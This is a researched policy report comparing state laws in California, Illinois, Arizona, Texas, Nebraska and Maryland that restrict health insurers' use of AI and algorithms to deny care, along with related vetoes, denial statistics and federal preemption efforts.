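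Insurers don't seem to read it that way either. The California Legislature's *AB 512* (2025), an analysis of a later bill, records that AHIP, the insurers' trade group, argued that participating plans would answer at least 80% of prior authorization requests in real time by 2027. Plans could hardly do that if a clinician had to read every request.

### Deadlines and disclosure

The sections that SB 1120 amended also set deadlines for utilization review. An insurer must decide an ordinary request for care before or during treatment within five business days of getting the information it reasonably needs, or within 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. It has 30 days to decide on care the patient has already received. If an insurer decides to stop covering care during a hospital stay, the care must continue until the treating doctor knows of the decision and has agreed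 to a suitable care plan.

A denial notice must include the clinical reasons and the criteria the insurer used. The notice to the doctor must also give the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible, which helps a doctor who wants to challenge the decision. Insurers do not have to disclose in any denial notice that software played a part.

Insurers must instead describe their use and oversight of these tools in written policies, which they file with the regulator and provide to patients, doctors or the public on request. A patient could learn from these policies that an insurer uses a tool for knee surgery requests, but probably not whether the tool affected their own request.

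### Enforcement so far

Either department may inspect a tool and, after offering a hearing, impose a penalty for each violation, but the law does not set the amount. A health care service plan that willfully violates the rules also commits a crime, according to the California Legislature (2025). The AI provisions do not give patients a right to sue.

Insurers must "periodically" review and revise their tools to improve accuracy, but the law sets no schedule, accuracy target or method of testing. So two insurers could run very different checks and both claim to comply.

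The Department of Managed Health Care told plans to show by March 21, 2025, how they would comply with new state laws, including SB 1120. In May 2025 the California Department of Insurance issued guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), which mostly repeats the law. It mainly adds that federal civil rights rules under the Affordable Care Act cover tools for prior authorization and medical necessity, so insurers subject to those rules must keep checking for the risk of discrimination and reducing it. The guidance doesn't explain how closely a clinician must examine a case or whether software may approve a request without a clinician.

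No audit or penalty under the AI rules was publicly known by late 2026, almost two years after they took effect. Insurers may be complying, or regulators may not have looked closely. The Department of Managed Health Care's periodic on-site surveys of health plans could eventually provide some evidence, since its survey reports must discuss compliance with this part of the law.

### What other states took from it

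Becker told Pluribus News after the signing that he hoped the law would show other states "one path forward". Several later laws contain very similar rules, as this table shows. It draws on the law firm Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026), KFF and KLRD.

| Rule in SB 1120 | States with a similar rule in a later law |
|---|---|
| Software must use the patient's own history or circumstances | Maryland, Washington, Alabama |
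| No decisions from group data alone | Maryland, Alabama |
| A qualified clinician must make the denial | Nebraska, Washington, Alabama |
| No discrimination | Maryland, Washington, Alabama |
| Regular checks of the software's performance | Maryland, Washington, Alabama |
| Regulators may inspect the software | Maryland, Nebraska, Texas |
| Limits on the use of patient data | Maryland |

Maryland and Alabama very likely took the ban on relying only on a "group dataset" from California, because the phrase is so unusual. Still, similar wording doesn't prove that one state copied another, and the federal Medicare rule could have inspired some of it.

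Some states that borrowed from California's law changed its terms. Maryland requires quarterly audits, while California requires only periodic review. Nebraska kept the list "deny, delay, or modify" but bars insurers only from relying solely on AI, which is a weaker limit than California's. Nebraska went further than California on disclosure by requiring insurers to announce their use of AI on a public website.

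### Why Newsom signed it and vetoed other bills

The day after signing SB 1120, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to test them and publish their safety plans. In his statement, quoted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, he objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large system, whether or not the model was used in "high-risk environments" or for critical decisions. SB 1120 regulates one high-risk use regardless of the model's size, which may explain why he signed it and vetoed SB 1047.

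KFF Health News contrasted SB 1120 with a broader, vetoed bill. It didn't name the bill, but said it had more rules on how the technology must work and a duty to disclose its use to regulators, clinicians and patients on request. The best match is probably AB 512, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 512* (2026), includes rules like these, but they are SB 1120's own rules, which appear there because a California bill has to reprint any section it amends. If this is the right bill, Newsom's veto left in place disclosure duties that had been law since January 2025, so it was not a rejection of AI disclosure.

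AB 512 would have cut the deadlines to three business days for ordinary electronic requests and 24 hours for urgent ones. In his veto message, which doesn't mention AI, Newsom wrote that this "may inadvertently increase the number of denials", because insurers would have to decide with incomplete or inaccurate information. He preferred SB 306, another Becker bill he had just signed. Under that law, insurers report which services need prior authorization, and regulators then list services that should no longer need it.

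Newsom vetoed a second insurance bill that month, and unlike the first, it contained a new disclosure duty. The California Legislature's *AB 682* would have required insurers to report how many of the claims they denied had at any point gone through AI or another predictive algorithm. That figure would have helped show how many denials are automated. In the veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 682* (2025), Newsom again cited SB 306 and called the bill's reporting rules "duplicative and conflicting." But SB 306's requirements, as he described them, cover the services that need prior authorization and would not provide that figure.

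The Sacramento lobbyist's theory that Newsom was protecting the tax revenue California gets from technology companies might help explain the SB 1047 veto. It fits the two insurance vetoes poorly because those bills mainly affected insurers, whose trade groups opposed both.

Newsom's record on other AI bills is mixed. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) lists vetoes of bills on children's chatbots, automated decisions by employers and digital replicas of people. He considered the first two too broad. But he signed SB 53, a revised attempt to regulate the largest models. In September 2026 he approved SB 503, which requires hospitals, clinics and medical practices to monitor clinical AI for bias, according to GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026). It does not list insurers among them.

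### The shorter Illinois law

Illinois also passed a law in 2024, HB 2472, which took effect on the same day as California's, January 1, 2025. Only a clinical peer may make an adverse determination under the law, and an insurer may not rely solely on an automated process to make one. A clinical peer is a licensed clinician qualified in the same or a similar field as the clinician who ordered the care.

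Illinois's law is arguably stricter than California's about who reviews a case. A family doctor might count as "competent" to judge a knee operation in California, while Illinois would expect a reviewer from orthopedics or a similar field. Illinois's law is also clearer than California's about approvals. According to Holland & Knight, it expressly lets an "accredited automated process" certify that care is necessary, so software can approve a request but can't refuse one by itself.

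Illinois's shorter rule is easier to understand and should need less revision as the technology changes. But it focuses on who makes the decision, and a clinical peer can still approve a bad recommendation without much thought. California's conditions on data, testing and inspection give a regulator more ways to find a faulty tool before patients complain. Illinois covers some of this through a March 2024 bulletin from its insurance department, which requires insurers to have written programs governing their AI. Neither state's 2024 law clearly covers downcoding, which Illinois addressed in a separate law in 2026.

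## Arizona, Texas and Nebraska in 2025

At least 17 bills to stop insurers from using AI alone to deny care were pending in 11 states in early February 2025, according to *Health insurers' use of AI to deny claims in US states' crosshairs* (Miller, 2025). By August, four of those states had enacted a law: Maryland, Arizona, Texas and Nebraska. Republicans hold the majority in the Arizona, Texas and Nebraska legislatures, though Nebraska's single chamber is officially nonpartisan and a Democrat introduced the state's bill.

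All three bills passed by wide margins despite opposition from insurers, but they regulate different things. Arizona's law sets out how a doctor must decide and does not mention AI. Texas's law restricts how insurers may use software. Nebraska's law does some of both as part of a much larger reform of prior authorization.

The votes and dates below come from the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems*, LegiPlex's *Texas Senate Bill SB815* (2025) and Plural's *LB 77* (2025).

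| | Arizona HB 2175 | Texas SB 815 | Nebraska LB 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Julie Willoughby, Republican | Charles Schwertner, Republican | Eliot Bostar, Democrat |
| Final votes | Senate 29–0, House 53–1 | Senate 30–0, House 116–13 | 46–2 |
| Governor who signed | Katie Hobbs, Democrat, May 12, 2025 | Greg Abbott, Republican, June 20, 2025 | Jim Pillen, Republican, June 4, 2025 |
| Applies from | July 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026, as plans start or renew | January 1, 2026 |

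### Arizona's duty of individual review

The Arizona Medical Association initiated HB 2175, and Willoughby, a registered nurse, sponsored it. The first version, the Arizona Legislature's *HB 2175* (2025), banned AI denials outright: "Artificial intelligence may not be used to deny a claim or a prior authorization." It did not define AI. It required a licensed health care provider to review each claim individually before a denial, and made skipping that review unprofessional conduct.

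At a hearing that February, Chad Heinrich, a lobbyist for Arizonans for Affordable Health Coverage, called the bill unnecessary because a licensed professional already had to review every claim. He also thought it was too broad. "Even having like an e-mail sort function could be considered AI," he said, according to Miller. The bill didn't define AI, so insurers and regulators could have argued at length over which tools it banned, though Heinrich's example was a stretch because sorting e-mail doesn't deny anyone's claim. The doctors' lobbyist apparently didn't notice that the missing definition was also a problem for her main example. That example, evidently Cigna's PxDx, was a list of fixed rules that a ban on "artificial intelligence" might well not have covered.

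The House narrowed the ban to denials that involve medical judgment and passed the bill 58–0. In March the Senate Finance Committee replaced the whole text, dropping the ban and the unprofessional-conduct clause and leaving only a duty of review. The full Senate then narrowed that duty.

As enacted, Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and can't rely solely on a recommendation from "any other source", which could be a neural network, a lookup table or a nurse's note. KLRD's summary lists any health care provider as a permitted reviewer, but the Senate removed that option before the bill passed.

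Heinrich was partly right about the existing law. A medical director with an Arizona license already had to sign and explain every prior authorization denial based on medical necessity, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2175*. But the fact sheet describes no such duty for claims after treatment, the kind PxDx handled. The Cigna case also suggests that a signature doesn't prove anyone read the file. HB 2175 therefore added a duty to review each case, for claims as well as prior authorizations.

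The legislature's budget staff also seem to have assumed that some claims were being denied without human involvement. In *HB 2175*, a note on the bill's likely cost, Moss (2025) warned that if the law covered the state employees' health plan, the state might have to pay for manual processing or pay claims "denied under current automated systems". Some of those denials may have been administrative, which the law doesn't cover. Lawyers disagreed about whether the law covered the state plan.

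The law covers only denials based on "medical necessity", so an insurer can still automatically refuse a request because a form is incomplete or the plan excludes the service. The House version also covered denials of experimental treatment, but the Senate removed them. This is a sizable gap because whether a treatment is experimental can be a hard medical question.

The law also does not cover downcoding, in which an insurer lowers the billing code on a claim and pays less. In Arizona PBS's *New AI and insurance claims* (2025), Michael Dunn, a family doctor on the medical association's board, described a patient who needed a cat bite cleaned and a tetanus shot. The insurer cut the billing code by two levels, which cost his practice about $100. Dunn was sure from the insurer's explanation that no human had reviewed the bill. Even if he was right, HB 2175 would not have helped him, because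 the insurer reduced the payment without finding the visit medically unnecessary.

The law creates no duty to disclose the use of AI and no new power to inspect software. In 2026 the Arizona Medical Association backed a separate bill, SB 1628, that would require insurers to report data on their denials. The bill was awaiting a House committee hearing that March, according to the association's *Arizona Legislature Advances Insurance Reforms on Prior Authorization and Claims Denials* (2026).

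### "Wholly or partly" in Texas

Texas bars insurers and the companies that review care for them from using an "automated decision system" to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". On its face, this is stricter than a sole-basis rule, under which an insurer can defend a denial by showing that a doctor had some other ground for it. In Texas, that wouldn't be enough if the software had made part of the decision.

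How much stricter the law is depends on what it means to "make" part of a decision, and the bill's history favors a fairly narrow reading. The committee version of *S.B. No. 815* (Texas Legislature, 2025) prohibited using such a system to "suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. The Senate cut that list to "make" on the floor. An insurer could argue that lawmakers deliberately allowed software to recommend denials, as long as a doctor makes them.

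There is a reasonable argument for a broader reading, because the word "partly" would be redundant if software could break the rule only by deciding a whole case by itself. If a program finds that a patient has not tried physical therapy for long enough, and a doctor denies a knee operation on that ground without checking, the program has arguably made part of the determination. If the doctor reads the records and reaches the same conclusion, the program probably has not made any part of it.

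The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) adds to the confusion by describing the ban in two ways. Schwertner's statement of intent describes a ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a denial, while the section-by-section account uses the enacted words, "wholly or partly". The statement is labeled "original", so it probably describes an earlier draft. The law grants no new rulemaking power to settle the question, so the insurance department may have to use its existing powers, or the courts may have to decide.

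The floor amendment removed two other protections. One would have required insurers to state in each explanation of benefits whether they had used AI in any part of the claims process, and to describe in plain language how. The other would have allowed only a Texas-licensed doctor in the same or a similar specialty to deny care that another doctor ordered. The enacted law makes a smaller change by requiring denial notices to describe the screening criteria as well as name their source.

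The state insurance commissioner may "audit and inspect at any time" how a reviewer uses automated decision systems. The commissioner doesn't need a patient's complaint or evidence of a violation first. This power is broader than the ban because it covers any use of such a system in utilization review, and the definition includes systems that only "suggest, or recommend" a decision. So the commissioner could examine a tool that recommends denials, even if using it is legal, and compare its recommendations with what the doctors decided. But the law sets no schedule for audits and doesn't require insurers to keep the records needed for that comparison.

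The ban does not apply to "administrative support or fraud-detection functions". The law doesn't define either term, so the exception could become important. For example, summarizing a patient's records for a reviewer sounds administrative, but a summary that omits a failed treatment can determine the outcome. Unlike Arizona's law, the Texas law covers denials of experimental care, because its definition of an adverse determination includes them.

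The Texas Medical Association, hospital groups and many specialists' societies supported the bill. The Texas Association of Health Plans (2025) testified against it while agreeing that no plan should "solely rely on AI" to refuse a request. The association wrote that Texas law already required a licensed physician to make every denial and that more prohibitions could discourage useful tools. It cited one plan's report of approvals up to 1,400 times faster than older methods. In a separate handout, *SB 815* (2025), it argued that the bill "reapplies" existing protections. Both documents date from February, before the committee rewrote the bill. The objection that the bill repeats existing law applies better to a ban on denials based solely on AI than to a ban on using AI "wholly or partly" to make them.

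The Texas Department of Insurance also gave the insurers' position some support. It told an Austin television station, in a report NewsNation carried as *Texas legislation considers AI rules for health insurance claims*, that it knew of no health plans using AI to deny claims, which "would clearly violate existing requirements". This is weak evidence that no plans were doing so, because by Schwertner's account the department had no clear authority to monitor how insurers used AI and may not have been able to tell.

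### Nebraska's AI clause in a wider reform

Most of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (LB 77, 2025) sets general rules for prior authorization rather than rules for AI. Insurers must accept a standard request form of no more than two pages and may not require prior authorization for emergency care. They must answer urgent requests within 72 hours, or 48 hours starting in 2028, and other requests within seven days. If an insurer misses the deadline, the request counts as approved.

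Under the law's AI section, an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm" may not be the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The law doesn't define the term. Companies that review care must disclose their use of such algorithms to the insurance department, doctors in their network and patients, and on a public website. The department may audit the companies' automated systems at any time, and the state may hire outside auditors.

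A separate section requires a physician to make every adverse determination in prior authorization, or a clinical peer if the person requesting the care isn't a physician. The sole-basis rule adds little for those denials, since software can't issue them anyway. It matters more for delays and for denials after treatment, which the physician requirement doesn't cover.

Another section bars insurers from paying or penalizing reviewers according to how many denials they issue. It might not stop a target like the one in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, where staff allegedly had to keep patients' stays close to a model's prediction, because that target concerned length of stay. Meeting it more often might well mean more denials, however.

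Doctors, hospitals and the retirees' group AARP supported the Nebraska bill at its hearing in February 2025. Ivan Mitchell, who runs a hospital in North Platte, described a patient who had spent days on a ventilator and needed a rehabilitation hospital. He testified to the Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2025) that an AI tool used by the insurer had denied the transfer. The patient stayed in Mitchell's hospital for more than ten weeks, and Mitchell estimated that the bed space could have served about 15 other patients. The hospital never learned why the insurer had found the care unnecessary.

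LB 77 may not have helped the patient Mitchell described. He said the insurer that used the tool faced a class action over an alleged 90% error rate, which matches the suits over nH Predict. Those suits concern Medicare Advantage, where federal rules apply. Mitchell didn't say what kind of plan the patient had, but if it was Medicare Advantage, the state's limits probably would not have applied to the denial.

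The law also excludes a "managed care agent" from its definition of an insurer, which probably leaves out the three companies that run Nebraska's Medicaid plans. Mitchell wanted the reform to include those companies, but he couldn't explain similar wording in the original bill when a senator asked about it.

Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska, the Nebraska Insurance Federation and a pharmacy benefit company opposed the bill at the hearing, and the insurers then won large concessions. The first version of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) allowed 12 hours for urgent requests and three days for others, exempted much cancer care from prior authorization and required annual reports on denials. None of these provisions survived, but the AI section passed almost word for word as Bostar had introduced it. Blue Cross joined the doctors and hospitals in praising the result.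 Insurers evidently cared much more about deadlines and exemptions than about a rule against AI-only denials, which many of them say they don't issue.

### Regulating the tool or the decision

A legislature that regulates the tool has to define it, and the definition can leave out systems that cause the same harm. If it regulates the decision instead, the definition matters less, but someone has to check whether the doctor actually exercised judgment.

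An insurer that uses a fixed-rule system like PxDx, with doctors signing off on its denials in batches after treatment, violates Arizona's law because the medical director has not reviewed each denial individually. This is true whether or not the system counts as AI. The insurer's best defense would be to argue that the denials are coding disputes rather than findings about medical necessity.

Texas law probably covers the system as well. It defines an algorithm as a computerized procedure made up of a set of steps, which easily includes a lookup. But an automated decision system must also use "data-based analytics", which the law doesn't define, and an insurer could argue that matching two codes isn't analytics. If the definition applies, a program whose output nobody checks has surely made at least part of the decision.

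In Nebraska, the same system could fall outside both of the main protections. A list of fixed rules is probably not an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm", and the requirement that a physician make the denial applies only to prior authorization. Older Nebraska law might still cover the system, but LB 77 does not clearly do so.

Predictive models raise harder questions. Suppose an insurer that these states regulate uses a tool like nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need nursing care, and its staff use the estimate to choose when a doctor should review the case. The doctor then reads the file and ends coverage.

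Arizona would allow this if the doctor's judgment were truly independent. The law doesn't restrict how the model selects patients for review, even if its estimates are consistently too short. It also doesn't specify what would show independence. If a doctor agreed with the model in 99 of 100 cases, the doctor might be deferring to it, or the model might be accurate.

Texas would also allow it on the narrow reading, because the estimate only prompted a review. The denial would be much harder to defend if the doctor gave the estimate as a reason for it. Nebraska's sole-basis rule would allow even that if the patient's records supplied another reason. But the insurer would have to disclose that it used AI, and regulators in both states could ask to see how the tool worked in practice.

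Arizona's approach is the better way to write the basic rule, since it applies to both old and new software and gives a named officer of the insurer a clear duty. Its weakness is in detecting violations, because Arizona's insurance department can enforce the law through its general powers over insurers, but HB 2175 gives the department no specific right to examine the software or learn how often doctors overrule it. Adding Texas's inspection clause would fill much of that gap without weakening the duty of review. Utah used wording similar to Arizona's in 2026.

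## Maryland's rules on AI tools and denial reports

Maryland passed the fourth of the 2025 laws, House Bill 820 (HB 820). LegiScan's *MD HB820* (2025) lists 21 Democratic and five Republican sponsors. Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, signed it in May, and it took effect on October 1. Much of its wording follows California's SB 1120, but HB 820 also added a question about AI to the quarterly reports in which Maryland insurers were already giving the state counts of their denials. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have collected a similar figure in California.

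### What the tools may do

HB 820 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" used in utilization review, which is broad enough to include fixed-rule systems like Cigna's PxDx. It applies to insurers, dental plans, outside review companies and pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for insurers. Drug and dental coverage together account for 72% of the denials that insurers report to the state.

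The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) requires a tool to base its determinations on the patient's clinical history, the individual circumstances presented by the requesting provider, "or" other relevant information in the patient's record. Because of that "or", a tool that used only one of these might comply. An insurer could argue that a diagnosis code on a bill is a clinical circumstance presented by the provider, though that reading seems strained. As in California, a tool may not rely solely on a "group dataset", discriminate illegally, or "directly or indirectly cause harm", which the law again leaves undefined. Companies may not use patient data beyond its "intended and stated purpose".

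A tool also may not replace the provider's role in making an adverse decision, Maryland's term for an adverse determination. Under older state law, a physician or a panel including one must make every adverse decision, according to *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, a presentation by Mary Kwei of the Maryland Insurance Administration, the state's insurance regulator. The physician must be certified, or eligible for certification, in the same specialty as the treatment and must know the treatment from clinical experience. This standard, like Illinois's, is stricter than California's.

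Under HB 820, a tool also "may not deny, delay or modify health care services". Unlike California's version, this rule is not limited to decisions about medical necessity. Taken literally, it would stop software from rejecting a request because the form was incomplete. The regulator seems to read it more narrowly. In *Definitions of Terms used by the MIA*, a 2026 presentation, Louis Butler, the head of the regulator's appeals unit, explains that AI may approve requests and payments but may not issue denials based on medical necessity. That also answers a question California left open for insurers, whether software may approve care by itself.

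Companies must file written policies on how they use and oversee their tools, and the insurance commissioner may inspect the tools. At least once a quarter, companies must review each tool's performance and outcomes and revise the tool if necessary. They conduct these reviews themselves, and the law sets no method or accuracy target.

### The AI question in the denial reports

An insurer must now state in each quarterly report whether it used AI, an algorithm or another software tool "in making the adverse decision". The Maryland Insurance Administration told insurers about the new form in *Bulletin 25-15* (2025), and they first had to use it for the report due on January 30, 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*.

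How an insurer answers this question depends on which uses of software it counts. Most requests pass through some software, so an insurer that counted the program that checked the form would answer yes for nearly every denial, while one that counted only software that made the decision should always answer no, because the law forbids such denials. Two insurers could easily give different answers when software selected a request for review or recommended refusing it. HB 820's definition of AI doesn't settle this, because it applies only to the section on tools, not the one on reports. In a September letter to a state workgroup on denials, the Maryland Hospital Association (2026) asked for clarity on which of these jobs AI does.

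The reports also omit the number of approved requests that went through the same software. An insurer's use of AI in 90% of its denials would be little evidence that AI made denials more likely if the insurer also used it in 90% of its approvals.

### What HB 1563 added

Before House Bill 1563, Maryland already required quarterly reports of adverse decisions and let the commissioner investigate significant increases. *AI health insurance laws*, a 2026 summary by the industry group RISE, credits the bill with both rules, but they appear in its text because the bill reprints the section it amends.

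The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 848* (2025) and its Senate twin require an insurer to explain any rise in its adverse decisions for a type of service of at least 10% in a calendar year, or 25% over three years. The insurer must describe any changes in "medical management" that contributed, any other known reasons, and what it did to find the cause. The commissioner may use the reports as grounds for a formal examination. An insurer that had introduced a new review tool would presumably have to mention it, although the rule doesn't refer to software.

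The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1563* (2026), which took effect on June 1, 2026, made narrower changes. The commissioner's annual summary must now include data on denials of care after a hospital stay, such as admissions to nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals. The commissioner may also examine an insurer with "a pattern" of denials related to emergency departments. The insurer must hand over all related documents, including any held by an outside review company, and pay for an independent review if the commissioner orders one. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-14* (2026), which summarizes the bill, describes this as clarifying the commissioner's authority.

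An earlier version of the bill would have barred insurers from refusing to pay for an emergency room visit solely because the patient turned out not to have had an emergency, but legislators removed that provision.

### How a quarterly count could expose a problem

Suppose an insurer denies 800 requests for physical therapy every quarter. On October 1 of the second year, it starts using a program that recommends which requests to deny.

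| Period | All claims per quarter | Therapy denials per quarter | Therapy denials per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 400,000 | 800 | 20 |
| Year 2, January–September | 400,000 | 800 | 20 |
| Year 2, October–December | 450,000 | 1,080 | 24 |
| Year 3 | 450,000 | 1,080 | 24 |

Denials rise 35%, from 800 to 1,080, in the quarter when the program arrives. At the old denial rate, that quarter's larger number of claims would have produced 900 denials. The growth in claims therefore explains 100 of the 280 extra denials and leaves 180 unexplained. The commissioner could see this in the report filed the following January.

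The total for year 2 is 3,480, which is 8.75% more than the 3,200 in year 1 and below the 10% threshold, so the insurer doesn't have to explain the increase. It has to explain only after year 3, when the total rises 24% to 4,320. By then the program has been running for 15 months. The public would have no earlier warning, because the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Appeals and Grievances Power BI Dashboard* shows denials by year rather than by quarter.

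The 180 denials might have nothing to do with the program. The insurer may have started requiring prior authorization for more kinds of therapy that quarter, or tightened its criteria. Doctors may have ordered more therapy for patients who didn't clearly need it. A change in how the insurer classifies denials could also explain the number, because the twelve categories sometimes overlap. Another state agency pointed out to the workgroup that a glucose monitor, for example, could count as equipment or as a pharmacy item.

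As with nH Predict, comparisons would help find the cause. The case against the program would be stronger if denials rose only at this insurer and only for services where the insurer used the program, and stronger still if patients began winning more of their appeals. But denials might also rise because the program flags unneeded care that reviewers used to miss. And a bad tool could leave the number of denials unchanged by refusing necessary care and approving an equal number of requests that a good reviewer would have refused.

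### What the published figures show

Maryland insurers issued 111,426 adverse decisions in 2024, 2.1% more than in 2023, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Health Care Appeals & Grievance Law 2024 Report* (2025). Some categories changed far more than the total:

| Type of service | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 62,210 | 63,958 | +2.8% |
| Physical, occupational and speech therapy | 3,630 | 4,565 | +25.8% |
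| Mental health | 652 | 1,627 | +149.5% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 135 | 238 | +76.3% |
| Emergency room | 199 | 61 | −69.3% |

Cigna's main company in Maryland issued 4,173 of the therapy denials, or 91%. CareFirst BlueChoice, which had about two and a half times as many members, issued 129. The gap is a good reason to ask Cigna how it reviews therapy, but it isn't evidence that AI was involved, because Cigna may require approval for therapy that CareFirst covers without review.

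Patients and their doctors filed 11,526 internal appeals, which Maryland calls grievances. Insurers overturned 49.9% of the appealed decisions and modified another 3.6%, together about 5.5% of the year's denials. The Administration investigated 395 complaints about denials that insurers had upheld, and in 264 of them the insurer or the regulator reversed or changed the decision. The hospital association wants future reports to include the reasons insurers reverse denials, since a reversal based on new records suggests a different problem from one based on the same file.

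The claims counts, which insurers began reporting in mid-2024, look unreliable for comparing companies. In the third quarter of 2024, CareFirst BlueChoice reported 5.7 claims per member and Cigna about one. Their members probably don't differ that much in how often they see a doctor, so the companies may be counting claims or members differently. Comparing one insurer's counts over time should be safer, as long as its counting method stays the same.

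A bigger limitation is that the data cover few people. State-regulated health insurance covered 42.8% of Marylanders under 65 in 1998 but about 17.4% in 2024. The reports leave out self-insured plans, Medicaid and Medicare Advantage. They also leave out what Maryland calls coverage decisions, such as refusals based on improper billing codes, so whether a denial appears in the data can depend on which reason the insurer gives.

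Much of the growth in denials may be in plans that the reports don't cover. In a July letter, the Maryland Hospital Association (2026) said that medical necessity denials by Medicare Advantage plans in the state rose 233% between fiscal years 2019 and 2024. Hospitals aren't neutral, because they lose money when insurers refuse to pay, but that increase is far larger than the regulator's 2.1%, even allowing for the different periods. UnitedHealthcare's main company reported only three nursing-facility denials in Maryland for 2024. The company's disputed use of nH Predict was in Medicare Advantage, which HB 1563's new data on care after hospital stays won't cover either.

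None of these figures covers AI, because they predate the new question. The Administration does not appear to have published any answers yet, and the report on 2025 can include answers from only one quarter of that year. The Administration's other work on AI has been mostly preparatory. It adopted the NAIC's model bulletin in April 2024, and in 2026 it joined a pilot of the NAIC's draft tool for examining insurers' AI systems. No penalty under HB 820 was publicly known by late 2026.

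### The insurers' objections

Maryland's insurers have opposed bills that went further than HB 820. In February 2025, Matthew Celentano, who heads the League of Life and Health Insurers of Maryland, testified against House Bill 697, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025). That bill, which died in April, would have required quarterly reports on how each insurer used AI. HB 820, by contrast, only added an item to a report that insurers already filed.

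The Maryland Insurance Administration (MIA) supported HB 820 in a 2025 letter to legislators, writing that the law "could assist the MIA in evaluating and contextualizing appeals and grievance data" and help it develop a way to examine AI systems. The League of Life and Health Insurers of Maryland (2026) later quoted that letter to argue against going further.

The League opposed House Bill 1385, a bill by HB 820's lead sponsor. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), an audit of an AI tool would have had to include an evaluation of a patient's medical records by a licensed professional who could override the tool. The League called the bill "duplicative at best", arguing that a human already makes every final decision, and asked legislators to let the existing rules work first.

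The request for time was reasonable, since insurers had probably filed the new form only once. The claim of duplication is weaker, because HB 820 requires a physician to make each denial but doesn't require a tool's auditors to reread patients' records, which is how they would find out whether physicians were correcting its mistakes. The bill is not in the regulator's summary of the health insurance laws enacted in 2026. Another bill would have required more reporting and human review of appeals against AI-assisted denials, but its sponsor withdrew it that February, according to LegiScan's *MD HB795* (2026).

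The next proposals may come from the workgroup, which the legislature created in 2025 to study the rise in denials. It missed its original deadline and was still preparing its report in September 2026. The hospital association has asked the workgroup to consider extending HB 820's protections to Medicaid's private plans and collecting data on administrative and partial denials. Washington has since gone further than Maryland in one respect by requiring annual reports on AI-aided denials.

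### Virginia

Maryland and Virginia have taken "very different approaches" to AI in health insurance, according to KFF Health News' *With Little Federal Regulation, States Are Left To Shape the Rules*, a summary of an April 2026 radio broadcast. Virginia is not on RISE's list of states with laws on AI in coverage decisions. If the list is complete, Virginia has no counterpart to the provisions in Maryland's HB 820 that bar software from denying care and require insurers to report whether AI was used in denials. Insurers in Virginia must still follow federal rules, including ERISA's requirement that private employers' plans give denied claims a full and fair review.

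For people insured through work, where the insurer issued the policy and who pays the claims often matter more than where they live, although the summary suggests that residence may determine how much of a role AI plays in their coverage. Maryland's regulator can't act on a complaint about a policy issued to an employer in another state, so it may be unable to help someone who lives in Bethesda, Maryland, but is insured through a Virginia employer. It may be able to help a Virginian insured through a Maryland employer. If both work for large employers with self-insured plans, neither state's insurance law is likely to protect them.

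## Trump's executive order and the proposals in Congress

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws. It doesn't mention insurers or health care, but its wording is broad enough to cover state limits on AI in coverage decisions. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one, and since 2025 its members have proposed several ways to do so. How a proposal would affect state insurance laws depends mostly on whether it covers only the development of AI models or also their use.

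### What Trump ordered

In his executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complains that state-by-state regulation creates 50 different regimes, which he considers especially hard on start-ups. He also objects that some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models and that some regulate business outside their borders. He wants Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard and his administration to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress does.

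The executive order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January 9 memo to staff, repeated the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a review of state AI laws that identified "onerous" ones and those the task force should consider challenging. At a minimum, the review had to cover laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or "deployers" to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. Insurers that use AI models are deployers, so the review could identify Nebraska's requirement that they disclose their use of AI on a public website, or Maryland's requirement that they answer a question about AI in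 their denial reports. Either requirement would be hard to prove unconstitutional, because courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services.

Trump also threatened the states' funding. States on Commerce's list would lose federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks. That money comes from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, which has about $42 billion to extend fast internet service. Every agency also had to consider whether it could deny discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws, or require those states to stop enforcing the laws while the grant lasts.

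A state's promise not to enforce an insurance law could greatly weaken it. California's AI rules give patients no right to sue, so if state regulators agreed not to enforce the rules, almost nobody else could. But the administration may not have the power to demand such a promise. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal money must be clear and related to the purpose of the program, and a rule about who may deny medical treatment seems to have little to do with broadband.

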